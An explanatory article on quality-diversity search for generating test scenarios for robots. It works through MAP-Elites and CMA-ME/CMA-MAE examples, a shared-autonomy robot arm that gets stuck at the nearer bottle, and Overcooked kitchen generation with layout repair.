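# Quality-diversity scenario generation for testing robots and autonomous vehicles

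## How a search can look for many different failures at once

Quality-diversity scenario generation tests robots, self-driving vehicles and other automated systems in simulation. A search algorithm varies the system's surroundings and the behaviour of the people or vehicles around it, runs the system in each variation, and collects the situations in which the system does badly. The tester chooses a few ways those situations should differ, such as how cluttered a room is or how careful a person is, and the algorithm looks for the worst outcome at every combination of them. The method comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that improves designs by changing them at random and keeping the changes that help. Around 2020, researchers began using it to test robots that work with people. Others have since used it to test driving software, football-playing agents and robots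 that follow written instructions.

### What the usual tests leave out

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024), a review by one of the main contributors to this work, begins with an imagined robot arm that helps someone steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the arm puts the pot back on the stove. A study with volunteers goes well. The arm is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty the pot. The arm lifts the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of what its joints can hold, and drops the boiling water.

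The volunteers never produced that accident because a user study covers only a few rooms and a few habits. User studies are still the only tests with real people in them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) treat them as fundamental in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, but complain about how few situations a study can cover.

Simulation covers more, because a program can draw kitchens and simulated users at random thousands of times and record how the robot does. This gives a fair picture of the robot's expected performance under the program's model of people, but it will seldom find failures that need two or three unusual things to coincide. Trying every combination is impractical, because ten settings for each of ten parameters make ten billion scenarios, which would take more than 300 years to simulate at one second each.

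A designer testing a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick would like to know how unsteady the person's hand can be before the arm goes wrong, or how far apart two bottles must stand before the arm can tell which one the person wants. Answering either question requires comparing failures from many different conditions. An optimiser asked only for the worst case doesn't provide that range. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that the worst case for such an arm is a person who pushes the stick the wrong way all the time. An optimiser finds this case quickly, but it is unlikely to happen and designers learn little from it.

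### Scenarios, measures and the archive

A *scenario* is one complete test case that specifies the settings of the environment and of any simulated people, vehicles or opponents in it. The search represents each scenario as a list of numbers, θ. The tested system follows a fixed *policy*, the rule or trained network that chooses its actions. A *rollout* is one run of the policy in a scenario.

Each rollout yields two kinds of result. The *objective*, f(θ), is the number the search tries to raise, usually how badly the tested system performed. The *measures*, m(θ), are the quantities along which scenarios should differ; many papers call them behaviour characteristics, descriptors or features. In the pot example, Nikolaidis proposes two measures, the distance between pot and stove and the rationality of the user's observed behaviour. The proposed objective is the negative of task performance.

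The search cuts the range of each measure into intervals, and the combinations of intervals form a grid, the *archive*. Every cell has room for one scenario. The scenario with the highest objective found so far in a cell is that cell's *elite*. If the archive has M cells and θᵢ is the scenario in cell i, the aim is to

maximise f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M) = Σᵢ f(θᵢ),

where an empty cell adds zero. The value of this sum at the end of a run is the *QD-score*. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a scenario at all. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, set out the general framework for such searches; the name and the score go back to a conference paper of theirs from the year before.

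Researchers usually report both numbers, because the QD-score combines how many cells are filled with how severe their failures are. Ten cells with a mild failure of 10 each and one cell with a severe failure of 100 give the same sum. The formula also counts every cell equally, as Pugh and colleagues acknowledge, so an elite that could occur in any kitchen adds as much to the score as an equally severe one that needs a freak coincidence. An archive therefore shows under which conditions a system can fail, but gives no estimate of how often it will.

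The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of measures. If each measure has ten intervals, two measures make a hundred cells and six make a million. This is one reason most archives have only two or three measures.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites is the basic algorithm for filling an archive. It starts with random scenarios, then repeatedly picks an elite at random, changes it slightly, and simulates the result. It keeps the new scenario if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

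This example uses the kitchen robot, an archive of nine cells and invented numbers. The two measures are the distance to the stove and the user's care, which is the share of steps that the simulated user carries out properly. The objective is the number of seconds the team needs. The simulator stops at 100 seconds, so a dropped pot or a stuck arm scores 100. The random scenarios at the start have left five elites, and the arrows in the table mark what the next three rounds of the loop change.

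| User's care | Short distance | Medium distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | empty | 80 |
| Middling | empty | 50 → 65 | empty |
| High | 20 | 30 | empty → 45 |

At the start, coverage is 5 out of 9 and the QD-score is 35 + 80 + 50 + 20 + 30 = 215.

In round one the algorithm happens to pick the elite that scores 30, which has a careful user and a medium distance. It moves the stove a little farther away. The new scenario takes 45 seconds and belongs in the cell for high care and long distance. That cell is empty, so the algorithm adds the scenario. Coverage rises to 6 out of 9 cells and the QD-score to 260.

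The second round starts from the elite that scores 80. A random change moves the stove closer and makes the user more attentive. The new scenario falls in the middle cell and scores 65 seconds, so it replaces the scenario there, which scores 50. Coverage stays the same and the QD-score rises to 275.

In round three the algorithm changes that new middle elite and gets a scenario with low care, a long distance and a 70-second delay. This delay is longer than those of five of the six elites, but the algorithm discards the scenario because its cell already contains one with an 80-second delay. Scenarios compete only with others in the same cell, so the scenario with a 20-second delay in the bottom left corner is kept. It is useful to a designer because it has the longest delay found so far with a careful user and a near stove.

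Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) were the first to use MAP-Elites, in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015. They wanted to give a six-legged robot many ways of walking in reserve, not to find failures. Thirty-six numbers described each gait, the objective was speed, and the six measures were the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five values per leg, the archive had 15,625 cells. A run simulated 40 million gaits in about two weeks on one multi-core computer and filled roughly 13,000 cells. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried gaits from the archive and was usually walking again in about a minute. Mouret and Clune (2015) described the algorithm in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, which they posted as a preliminary draft because other groups were already using it and wanted something to cite. *DEI* (2026)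 still presents MAP-Elites as the canonical quality-diversity algorithm.

Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, call it the central hypothesis of the field that searching all cells together works better than running a separate optimiser for each. The grid above illustrates their reasoning. A scenario's cell is known only after the rollout, so a separate search for careful users with a distant stove would have to discard every candidate that came out with a medium distance. The joint search puts that candidate in the medium cell, where it may later serve as a stepping stone back to the long one. Mouret and Clune point to a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did.

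The same two authors warn that a cell in an archive of failures can stay empty either because no scenario has that combination of measures or because the search did not find one. The grid looks the same in both cases, so an empty cell is not evidence that the system is safe there.

Running forty million simulations is practical for a walking robot in a simple physics engine. Simulating a robot arm with a person is much slower, so some later projects train a *surrogate model*, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a simulation, so that they can run fewer simulations.

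### Why random scenarios bunch together

Drawing every parameter uniformly at random spreads the scenarios evenly over the parameters but very unevenly over the measures.

The distance between objects is a good example of this. If two small objects are placed at random on a shelf one metre long, the chance that they end up more than 90 centimetres apart is 1 in 100, because they must land near opposite ends. The chance that they lie within 10 centimetres of each other is 19 in 100. If the archive divides distance into ten equal intervals, the bottom one therefore gets nineteen times as many samples as the top one, on average. With ten objects, the chance that all of them lie within 10 centimetres of one another is about nine in a billion, although that is an ordinary way to leave things on a shelf.

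Nikolaidis gives the example of the average distance between objects. When objects are placed at random, this distance is almost always near its expected value, so scenes with everything close together or far apart practically never occur. A tester would want to see these scenes, because a robot may well confuse objects that are close together.

The same effect occurs with measures other than distances, because many measures add up or average a large number of parameters, and averages have little spread. The average of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). This is 0.29 for a single number, 0.065 for twenty and 0.029 for a hundred, so about 95 per cent of averages of a hundred numbers fall between 0.44 and 0.56. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues worked this out for measures that are plain sums of the parameters in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for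 the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019).

MAP-Elites does better than random sampling because it starts from elites, and changing an elite at the edge of the filled region can produce a solution beyond it. But the changes are still random, and when a solution has many parameters, most small changes cancel out in the sum and lead back to the crowded middle. In tests by Fontaine and colleagues on a standard mathematical function, MAP-Elites filled 40 per cent of the archive when a solution had 20 parameters and 16 per cent when it had 100.

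### Giving the search a direction

The remedy came from an optimiser called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Hansen (2016) describes in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. The algorithm draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around a centre point. It ranks them by the objective and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better ones, typically the better half. Then it adjusts the width and shape of the bell. For example, if a greater distance together with a slower user keeps producing long delays, the bell stretches in the direction that changes both, and the next batch contains more such candidates. CMA-ES suits simulators because it uses only the ranking of the candidates and needs no formula for the objective.

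On its own CMA-ES finds one peak. Fontaine and colleagues kept its machinery and changed what it ranks by. Their algorithm, CMA-ME, scores a candidate θ′ by how much it improves the archive:

Δ = f(θ′) − f(θₑ),

where θₑ is the elite in the cell to which θ′ belongs. For an empty cell, Δ is just f(θ′), and CMA-ME ranks every candidate that opens a new cell ahead of all those that improve an old one.

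Suppose the three candidates from the kitchen example arrive in one batch and are compared with the archive as it was at the start. CMA-ES ranks them 70, 65, 45. CMA-ME ranks the 45 first because it opens a new cell, the 65 second because it improves on its cell's elite by 15, and the 70 last because it falls 10 short of its cell's elite. This reverses the order, and with it the direction in which the search will move.

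Fontaine and colleagues tried CMA-ME on the digital card game *Hearthstone*, where each candidate was a small neural network that played the game. Each algorithm tested 50,000 networks in each of five trials. The best network from CMA-ME won 64.1 per cent of its games, compared with 48.6 per cent for MAP-Elites and 43.4 per cent for CMA-ES, which optimised only for playing well. The researchers suspect that aggressive play wins a few games early on, and that an optimiser that follows those wins never finds the slower strategies that are better in the end. CMA-ME's QD-score was also more than double that of MAP-Elites.

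CMA-ME lost this advantage on a coarser archive of 100 × 100 cells, where it covered 43 per cent and plain MAP-Elites covered 51 per cent on the same kind of mathematical function. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) reports these figures and lists three weaknesses of CMA-ME: it does badly on coarse archives, searches poorly where the objective is flat, and leaves good regions too early.

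The formula for Δ can make the search leave a region too early. If a cell holds a scenario worth 0.3 and the search finds one worth 99, the improvement is 98.7 and the search moves in that direction. If it finds one worth 100 in the same cell in the next round, the improvement is only 1, so the search turns elsewhere, even though it has just found the best scenario so far and there may be more to find nearby. Such a search will often miss rare failures that take many small steps to reach.

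The successor, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t and measures improvement against that, Δ = f(θ′) − t. When a candidate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises part of the way towards it:

t ← (1 − α)t + αf(θ′).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.5, the threshold starts at 0, and the search finds five scenarios in a row that each score 100 and belong to the same cell.

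| Visit to the cell | Improvement under CMA-ME | Threshold in CMA-MAE before the visit | Improvement under CMA-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 93.75 | 6.25 |

CMA-ME gives no further reward for the cell after one visit. CMA-MAE halves the reward with each visit, so the search explores the area around the cell for a while before moving on. CMA-MAE behaves like CMA-ES when α = 0, because the threshold never changes, and like CMA-ME when α = 1, because the threshold immediately becomes the newest accepted score.

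The soft threshold can let a worse scenario replace a better one. After the first visit the threshold is 50, so a scenario that scores 60 would replace the one that scored 100. Programs that use CMA-MAE therefore keep the true elites in a separate store.

### When every failure scores the same

Flat objectives are common because simulated robot tests have a time limit. In the kitchen example, every scenario that runs out of time scores 100, so the score doesn't separate the failures a tester most wants to tell apart, such as the arm dropping the pot, freezing halfway, or going back and forth between two places.

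CMA-ES cannot use tied scores to direct its search, because no candidate ranks above another. CMA-ME gets a signal once per cell, because the first time-out in an empty cell counts as an improvement of 100 and every later one in that cell counts as 0. Once a whole batch falls into cells that already hold a time-out, CMA-ME cannot rank the candidates either, so it restarts from another elite and often gets stuck again.

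With CMA-MAE the thresholds only ever rise, and they rise most in the cells the search has visited most often. In the table, one more time-out is worth 6.25 in a cell with four earlier visits and 50 in a cell with one. The ranking therefore favours less visited cells without needing a separate rule, and the search moves towards kinds of failure it has seldom seen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that CMA-MAE always moves towards the less visited parts of the archive when the objective is perfectly flat, α is strictly between 0 and 1, and the starting threshold is below the flat value.

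They also built a test function with a large plateau to measure the effect. After 10,000 iterations, averaged over 20 trials, CMA-ME had covered 35 per cent of the archive, MAP-Elites 47 per cent and CMA-MAE 79 per cent. MAP-Elites did better than CMA-ME because it doesn't rely on a ranking. The exact value of α made little difference between 0.001 and 0.1, where coverage stayed between 78 and 83 per cent, but coverage fell to 19 per cent at α = 0 and 34 per cent at α = 1.

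The algorithm's designers obtained these results on a formula, not in a simulator. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as the proof predicts. How much it helps with a real simulator depends on how large the simulator's flat regions are. Nikolaidis expects these regions to matter a great deal, because a search that cannot leave the first cluster of time-outs will keep finding the same failure.

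## A robot arm that guesses what its user wants

Fontaine and Nikolaidis presented their test of a joystick-steered robot arm at the 2021 *Robotics: Science and Systems* conference. They used MAP-Elites to look for failures with steady and unsteady users and with bottles at different distances. In a longer journal version, published in 2022, they also used CMA-ME. The failure that surprised them most can happen even when the user's hand is steady.

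### Helping before the goal is clear

Robot arms of this kind help people with disabilities eat or pick things up, but steering one is hard work. The arm's hand moves and turns in six independent ways and a joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep switching between control modes. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which users of such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

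In *shared autonomy*, the user steers and a program adds movements. To help, the program needs some idea of which object the user wants. Many earlier systems waited until they could predict the goal with confidence before moving towards it. In a feeding test by Javdani and colleagues, a system of this type helped only 31 per cent of the time and took an average of 29 seconds to predict the goal confidently enough to start.

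Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that helps from the beginning. It keeps a probability for each possible goal, together called the *belief*, and looks for movements that are useful for several goals. If three bites of food lie on a plate, the arm can bring the fork to the plate and turn it the right way long before it is clear which bite the user wants.

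The program updates the belief by working out how wasteful each joystick input would be if a given object were the goal. Let x be the position of the arm's hand and u the user's input. V_g(x) is the cost of getting from x to goal g by the best route, and Q_g(x, u) is the cost of making the input u first and taking the best route from there. The program then scores the input by

p(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

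An input that is ideal for goal g wastes nothing and scores 1, and the score falls exponentially as the waste grows. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two bottles are equally likely to be the goal at first, and the user's push wastes 0.1 if the goal is the left bottle and 1.1 if it is the right one. The left bottle's probability then rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

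The program then chooses the movement a with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum over all goals of

b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a),

where b(g) is the belief in goal g. An exact solution would also consider movements that only serve to find out more about the user's intentions, and computing it is impractical for an arm that moves continuously. The program therefore calculates as if the true goal will become known at the next step, which is where the name *hindsight optimization* comes from. This makes the estimated cost too low, never too high. Javdani and colleagues think the shortcut suits a joystick because the user supplies new information all the time anyway, and it is fast enough to run fifty times a second.

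The researchers also tried hindsight optimization on people. Ten participants, all with experience in robotics, used it to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less than with *policy blending*, an older method that mixes the user's commands with the program's. They also felt less in control, and one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding test, a harder task with 23 participants, users preferred hindsight optimization.

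Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested this method because it was widely used and had worked well for them in many settings. Prediction and movement also affect each other at every step, so testing each separately would not show how the whole system behaves.

### The bottles and the simulated user

In the simulation, a lightweight Jaco arm faces a table. The search places two or three bottles in a 25 by 20 centimetre area within the arm's reach. The arm runs the publicly available code for hindsight optimization and can grasp each bottle in one place, on the side facing the arm.

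The simulated user wants one particular bottle. The program draws a straight line from the arm's hand to that bottle, marks five evenly spaced waypoints along it, and shifts each waypoint sideways by a disturbance dᵢ of up to 5 centimetres in either direction. The user always pushes the joystick towards the next waypoint, in proportion to the distance still to go. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this rule because in their pilot tests people pushed hard when they wanted to correct the arm and eased off once it took over.

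A scenario with two bottles is therefore a list of nine numbers, made up of four coordinates and five disturbances. The same list always produces the same rollout, because neither the user nor the arm behaves randomly. The objective is the time until the hand reaches the right bottle, and the simulation stops after 10 seconds.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis defined three measures and used them in pairs. The *distance between goals* is

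‖g_H − g_N‖,

where g_H is the position of the bottle the user wants and g_N that of the bottle nearest to it. It runs from 0 to 32 centimetres, in 25 intervals. The *variation* in the user's input is

√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²),

which is 0 for a straight path and about 11 centimetres when all five waypoints are as far out as they can be. It has 100 intervals.

The third measure is an estimate of the user's *rationality*. It relies on a common model of imperfect choice, in which the probability of an input u is proportional to

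exp(−β · (‖u‖ + ‖x + u − g_H‖)).

The inner bracket is the length of the step plus the distance that would remain after it, so it is smallest for a step straight towards the bottle. At β = 0 every input is equally likely, and as β grows, the model assigns more probability to inputs that head for the bottle. The program starts with a range of possible values for β and updates their probabilities six times, at the starting position and at each waypoint. The measure is the most probable value after the last update, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 with 101 intervals. The waypoints generate the user's inputs, and the program uses the model only to interpret them.

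### How much each search covered

The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, which searched only for long delays. MAP-Elites started from 100 random scenarios and then made small random changes to elites, roughly a centimetre for a bottle and half a centimetre for a waypoint. Each trial tested 10,000 scenarios and took about twenty minutes on a 64-core computer. The table gives averages over five trials.

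| Measures | Result | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Coverage | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| | QD-score | 3,464 | 4,540 | 10,128 |
| Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Coverage | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| | QD-score | 7,782 | 7,422 | 11,216 |
| Distance and variation, 3 bottles | Coverage | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |
| | QD-score | 7,586 | 7,265 | 11,204 |

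MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score in all three cases, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Its QD-score was highest because it filled more cells. Each archive had about 2,500 cells, so multiplying by coverage gives the number of filled cells, and dividing the QD-score by that number gives the average delay per elite. With distance and rationality as measures, the average is 7.3 seconds for CMA-ES, 6.4 for MAP-Elites and 6.2 for random sampling. CMA-ES also has the highest average in the other two cases. Both this and its low coverage would be expected, because CMA-ES optimises only for delay and Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted its scenarios into cells only afterwards.

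The comparison with random sampling is more interesting for a tester, because many people would try random sampling first. It did worst when rationality was one of the measures. A single badly placed waypoint can lower the estimate of β, so nearly all randomly sampled users ended up at the low end of the scale.

Random search also rarely finds very steady users, because all five disturbances have to be small at once. If each is uniform between −5 and 5 centimetres, the chance that their combined variation stays below 1 centimetre is about 1 in 19,000. A random search of 10,000 scenarios will more often than not contain no such user. MAP-Elites can reach these users in stages, moving from a fairly steady user to a steadier one. The unexpected failure occurred among these steady users.

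### Stuck at the nearer bottle

The researchers replayed elites from different parts of the archives to see what had gone wrong. Much of what they saw was as expected. When the bottles stood far apart and the user was steady, the arm did its job quickly. However, *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) later searched the same task with a surrogate model and found failures under those conditions. Very unsteady users steered the arm towards the wrong bottle, and the program then helped them reach it. In one such scene, the arm reached the right bottle when the researchers set the disturbances to zero.

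But Fontaine and Nikolaidis also found time-outs where the variation was close to zero. In the scene they describe, one bottle stands close behind the other from the arm's viewpoint, and the user steers almost perfectly towards the rear one. The arm moves to the front bottle and stays there until time runs out, although the user is still pushing towards the rear bottle.

They traced this to two things, the cost function in the published code and the way the simulated user's push fades. Javdani and colleagues had set the cost of each time step to

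α if d > δ, and (α/δ) · d if d ≤ δ,

where d is the distance from the hand to the place where it would grasp the object, δ is a fixed threshold and α a constant. The cost is flat far from the object and falls linearly to zero close to it. They had noticed that people move quickly while they are far away and slow down to line up the hand at the end. With the linear part, a user who lingers near an object makes that object more probable, and this helps with lining up.

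When the bottles stand in a column, the trouble starts because the program has too little information to tell which one the user wants. Both bottles lie in the same direction, so a push straight ahead is about equally good for either, and the program's belief stays near fifty-fifty. At this point, the user and the program both correctly move the hand forward.

Then the hand comes within δ of the front bottle. Suppose the user's push is very weak at this point. The push alone would hardly move the hand, so the cost of the remaining route stays about the same, and the score of the input reduces to exp(−cost of this step). For the rear bottle, if it is still more than δ away, that is exp(−α). For the front bottle it is exp(−αd/δ), which is larger. Each step therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the front bottle by

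exp(α(1 − d/δ)).

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 5 centimetres and d = 1 centimetre. The factor is then only 1.08 per step, but at fifty steps a second the odds go from even to about 55 to 1 within one second.

The push is weak because the simulated user pushes in proportion to the hand's distance from the next waypoint. The code adds this push to the program's own movement, which pulls the hand towards the front bottle because the program now rates that bottle as almost certainly the user's goal. Close to a waypoint, the two commands cancel out and the hand stops. Because the hand doesn't reach the waypoint, the user never moves on to the next one or pushes any harder.

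Javdani and colleagues had tried to avoid a similar problem. If the program treated the arm's own movements as evidence of what the user wants, its help would keep raising the probability of whichever goal it already rated most likely. They therefore based the estimate of the user's goal on the joystick inputs alone. But the score of an input also depends on where the hand is, and the program helped move the hand next to the front bottle.

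Fontaine and Nikolaidis checked their explanation by removing the linear term from the cost function. The arm then reached the correct bottle in the column scene and in a scene with a very unsteady user. This fits the calculation above, because a weak push no longer favours the nearer bottle when the cost is flat. They also had the user push as hard as possible towards the rear bottle, and the arm was no longer stuck. A full-strength push outweighs the program's pull and also matches the program's model of a user who wants the rear bottle.

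So a real user could always reach the right bottle eventually, but would have to work against the robot's assistance, which could be tiring for the people these arms are meant to help. Something similar had already happened in the grasping trial by Javdani and colleagues, where participants who preferred policy blending often pushed against the assistance of hindsight optimization.

The two checks are convincing evidence for the cause, at least in the scenes where the researchers tried them. The best repair is still unclear, because the linear term was meant to help users line up the hand, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not measure how much harder this becomes without it. They suggest keeping the term and making δ proportional to the distance between the objects, so that objects close together have smaller zones. Another option is to penalize movements that make the belief very one-sided.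 The program could also allow for a small chance that the user has switched goals, which would keep any goal's probability from falling to zero. Nikolaidis later wrote that he and Fontaine had used the failures to refine the cost function and stop the arm from failing.

### When two safe paths lead to a collision

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used the search to compare hindsight optimization with *linear policy blending*, which computes the arm's movement as

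α · (program's command) + (1 − α) · (user's command).

Here α is the program's share, which depends on how confident its prediction is. Blending is simple and leaves the user more control, and many assistive systems use it. Pete Trautman showed on theoretical grounds in 2015 that blending can be unsafe near obstacles, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to see whether a search would find this on its own.

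The researchers put an object for the arm to grasp on the table, with an obstacle between it and the arm. The search varied the sideways positions of the object and the obstacle, along with five disturbances in the user's path. The measures were the sideways distance between the two objects, how much the user's path varied, and whether the hand hit the obstacle. Each rollout ended when the arm reached the goal, a collision occurred or 15 seconds passed. The researchers ran MAP-Elites once for each method, with 20,000 scenarios, and fixed the program's share in blending at 0.6.

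Blending led to many collisions, some with a nearly perfect user. In those cases the user steered round one side of the obstacle and the program round the other. If the program moves the hand to the right at 10 centimetres a second and the user moves it to the left equally fast, the blend is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 centimetres a second to the right. The hand goes almost straight ahead and hits the obstacle, although either path alone would have been safe. When the objects were far enough apart sideways to leave a nearly straight path to the goal, collisions happened only with very unsteady users.

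The archive for blending was 69 per cent full and the one for hindsight optimization 47 per cent. Half of the cells are reserved for collisions, so higher coverage indicates worse performance by the tested system. Hindsight optimization left that half almost empty, and the researchers attributed its few collisions to delays in the simulator. In scenarios without a collision, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimization 6.70. Opposing commands slow a blended movement down even when they don't cause a crash. When the goal was exactly behind the obstacle, the arm under hindsight optimization sometimes alternated between reaching for the object and backing away until time ran out.

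This is good evidence against blending, because the search found the failure that the theory predicts and the replays show how it happens. It is weaker evidence for hindsight optimization. In this test, the program used the joystick only to infer the user's goal, and with only one object to grasp, there was nothing to infer. The arm in effect steered itself, so even a very unsteady user could not push it into the obstacle. A table with an obstacle and several possible goals would have been a harder test. The researchers also wrote the obstacle avoidance for this experiment themselves, treating the obstacle as a sphere, because the published code was written for a direct path to the goal.

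### From the simulator to a real arm

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm, with a person at the joystick, so the failures can also happen outside the simulator. But they set up the scenes to match the archive, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often people would get into such situations by themselves. The archive doesn't measure this either, because it keeps only the slowest scenario in each cell.

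The simulated user is the hardest part of the study to assess. Its fading push is one of the two causes of the column failure, and the rule for that push, though it comes from pilot tests, is only one of many possible rules. A person who saw the arm stop at the wrong bottle would probably push harder, which the simulated user never does. Fontaine and Nikolaidis say they concentrated on searching the scenarios and not on making them realistic. For users who behave partly at random, they suggest running each scenario several times and averaging the results, which takes more simulations.

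The researchers also found two problems with their measures. Rationality has no natural upper limit, so the elites with very steady users piled up at the edge of the archive. None of the three measures records whether the bottles stand in a column. The search found such scenes because they cause long delays, but the researchers recognised the pattern only when they replayed the elites. They propose adding a measure of alignment and searching again, and they recommend using each round of failures to choose measures for the next. To find out how realistic the failures are, they suggest placing real objects where the archive has them and checking whether volunteers who steer freely make the arm fail in the same way.

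## Kitchens that make a team of two work badly, and maps that slow robot fleets

The search in the joystick study moved two or three bottles on a table. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, used a search to lay out a whole kitchen where a robot and a person cook together. The researchers kept the robot's program the same and looked at how much the layout alone changed how the two worked together.

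### Two cooks and a robot that plans

The kitchens come from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to test coordination (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a grid of tiles. To make a soup, they put three onions into a pot, one at a time, and let them cook. Then one of the cooks fetches a dish, fills it with soup and takes it to the serving point. In the version Fontaine and colleagues used, the pair has 100 time steps to deliver two soups.

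The robot plans its actions rather than learning them from practice. It stores the best routes for any pair of destinations in advance, but it doesn't know whether its partner is going for an onion, a dish or something else. It therefore keeps a probability for each of these subtasks and raises the probability of those the partner walks towards. It then chooses its own subtask with the lowest expected cost, using the same shortcut as the joystick arm's program.

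The simulated partner follows fixed rules. It always takes the most urgent subtask, doesn't plan ahead and ignores the robot. When the two block each other, the simulator moves both at random until they are free. These random moves make the results for the same kitchen vary, so the researchers ran each kitchen 50 times and took the median.

### Searching the input of a kitchen generator

A kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles with eight types of object allows 8¹⁵⁰ arrangements, a number with 136 digits. Hardly any look like a kitchen that a person would design. Fontaine and colleagues therefore trained a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks. One produces kitchens from random numbers, and the other is trained to distinguish them from human-made ones. As both improve, the first network's kitchens come to resemble the human-made ones. The training set contained 77 kitchens the researchers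 had copied by hand from the commercial game, plus their mirror images.

After training, the generator turns any list of 32 numbers into a kitchen. The search algorithm, CMA-ME, varies these numbers rather than the tiles themselves. For each list, the generator draws a kitchen, a solver repairs it, and the simulator runs the two cooks in it. Each search tested 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors.

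The approach came from research on video games. In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) used the optimiser CMA-ES to search the inputs of a *Super Mario Bros.* level generator. This works if a designer can express the desired level as a single objective. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the optimiser with quality-diversity search. They named the method *latent space illumination* because a generator's possible inputs form its latent space. Their objective was how far a game-playing program got through the level.

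When the measures were the number of enemies and the number of objects high above the ground, CMA-ME filled 21.5 per cent of the archive, MAP-Elites 19.4 per cent, random sampling 11.1 per cent and CMA-ES 8.0 per cent. In an online study, 91 participants watched the program play ten of the levels and rated those with more raised objects and more enemies as harder.

The advantage almost disappeared with eight yes-or-no measures of what the program did in the level, such as stomping on an enemy or collecting a coin. CMA-ME filled 9.4 per cent of the 256 cells, and random sampling filled 8.9 per cent. The game-playing program runs for the exit and ignores everything else, and even the human-made levels covered only 20 cells. Measures of behaviour are therefore useful only if the tested system can be made to behave in different ways.

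### Repairing a kitchen that cannot work

Generators of this kind copy the look of their training examples much better than the rules that make those examples playable. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, trained one on 50 levels of *The Legend of Zelda*, and only 24.3 per cent of the levels it produced were playable. A generated kitchen may lack a pot, or a counter may block the way to the onions.

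The Mario search handled unplayable levels by giving them low scores in its objective. Nikolaidis argues against this because the search runs many simulations on invalid scenarios, and because the objective can no longer be reserved for what the tester wants to measure, such as how badly the team performs. Repairing each kitchen before simulating it avoids both problems.

The repair solves a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each tile and each type of object, a variable is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. The constraints require one object type per tile, one human, one robot, and one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points. Only counters and other objects that block movement may stand on the border. To ensure that the cooks can reach everything they need, the program models a flow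 from the human's tile. One unit must arrive at every floor tile and every object the cooks need, and no flow may pass through a counter.

Many kitchens satisfy these constraints, and the solver looks for the one with the lowest

20 · (number of objects deleted) + 1 · (total number of tiles that objects move).

Adding an object carries no extra penalty, because it must take the place of something else. Here is a small invented kitchen before and after repair, with C for counter, O for onions, P for pot, D for dishes, S for serving point, H for human, R for robot and a dot for floor.

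| Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|
| `O C P C C` | `C O P C C` |
| `C H . . C` | `C H . . D` |
| `C . . R S` | `C . . R S` |
| `C C C C C` | `C C C C C` |

The first kitchen is invalid because the onions are in a corner, where no cook can stand next to them, and there are no dishes. Swapping the onions with the counter beside them adds 2 to the total change, because each moves by one tile. Replacing a counter with a dish dispenser adds 20, which brings the total to 22. No valid kitchen requires a smaller total change, although some require the same.

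Zhang and colleagues show a *Zelda* level in which a solver that changes as few tiles as possible turns an enemy into a wall. With a penalty of 10 for a deletion and 1 for a move, the solver instead swaps the enemy with a neighbouring piece of wall, and the level keeps all its enemies. This method made all 1,000 of their generated levels playable, taking an average of 0.13 seconds per level.

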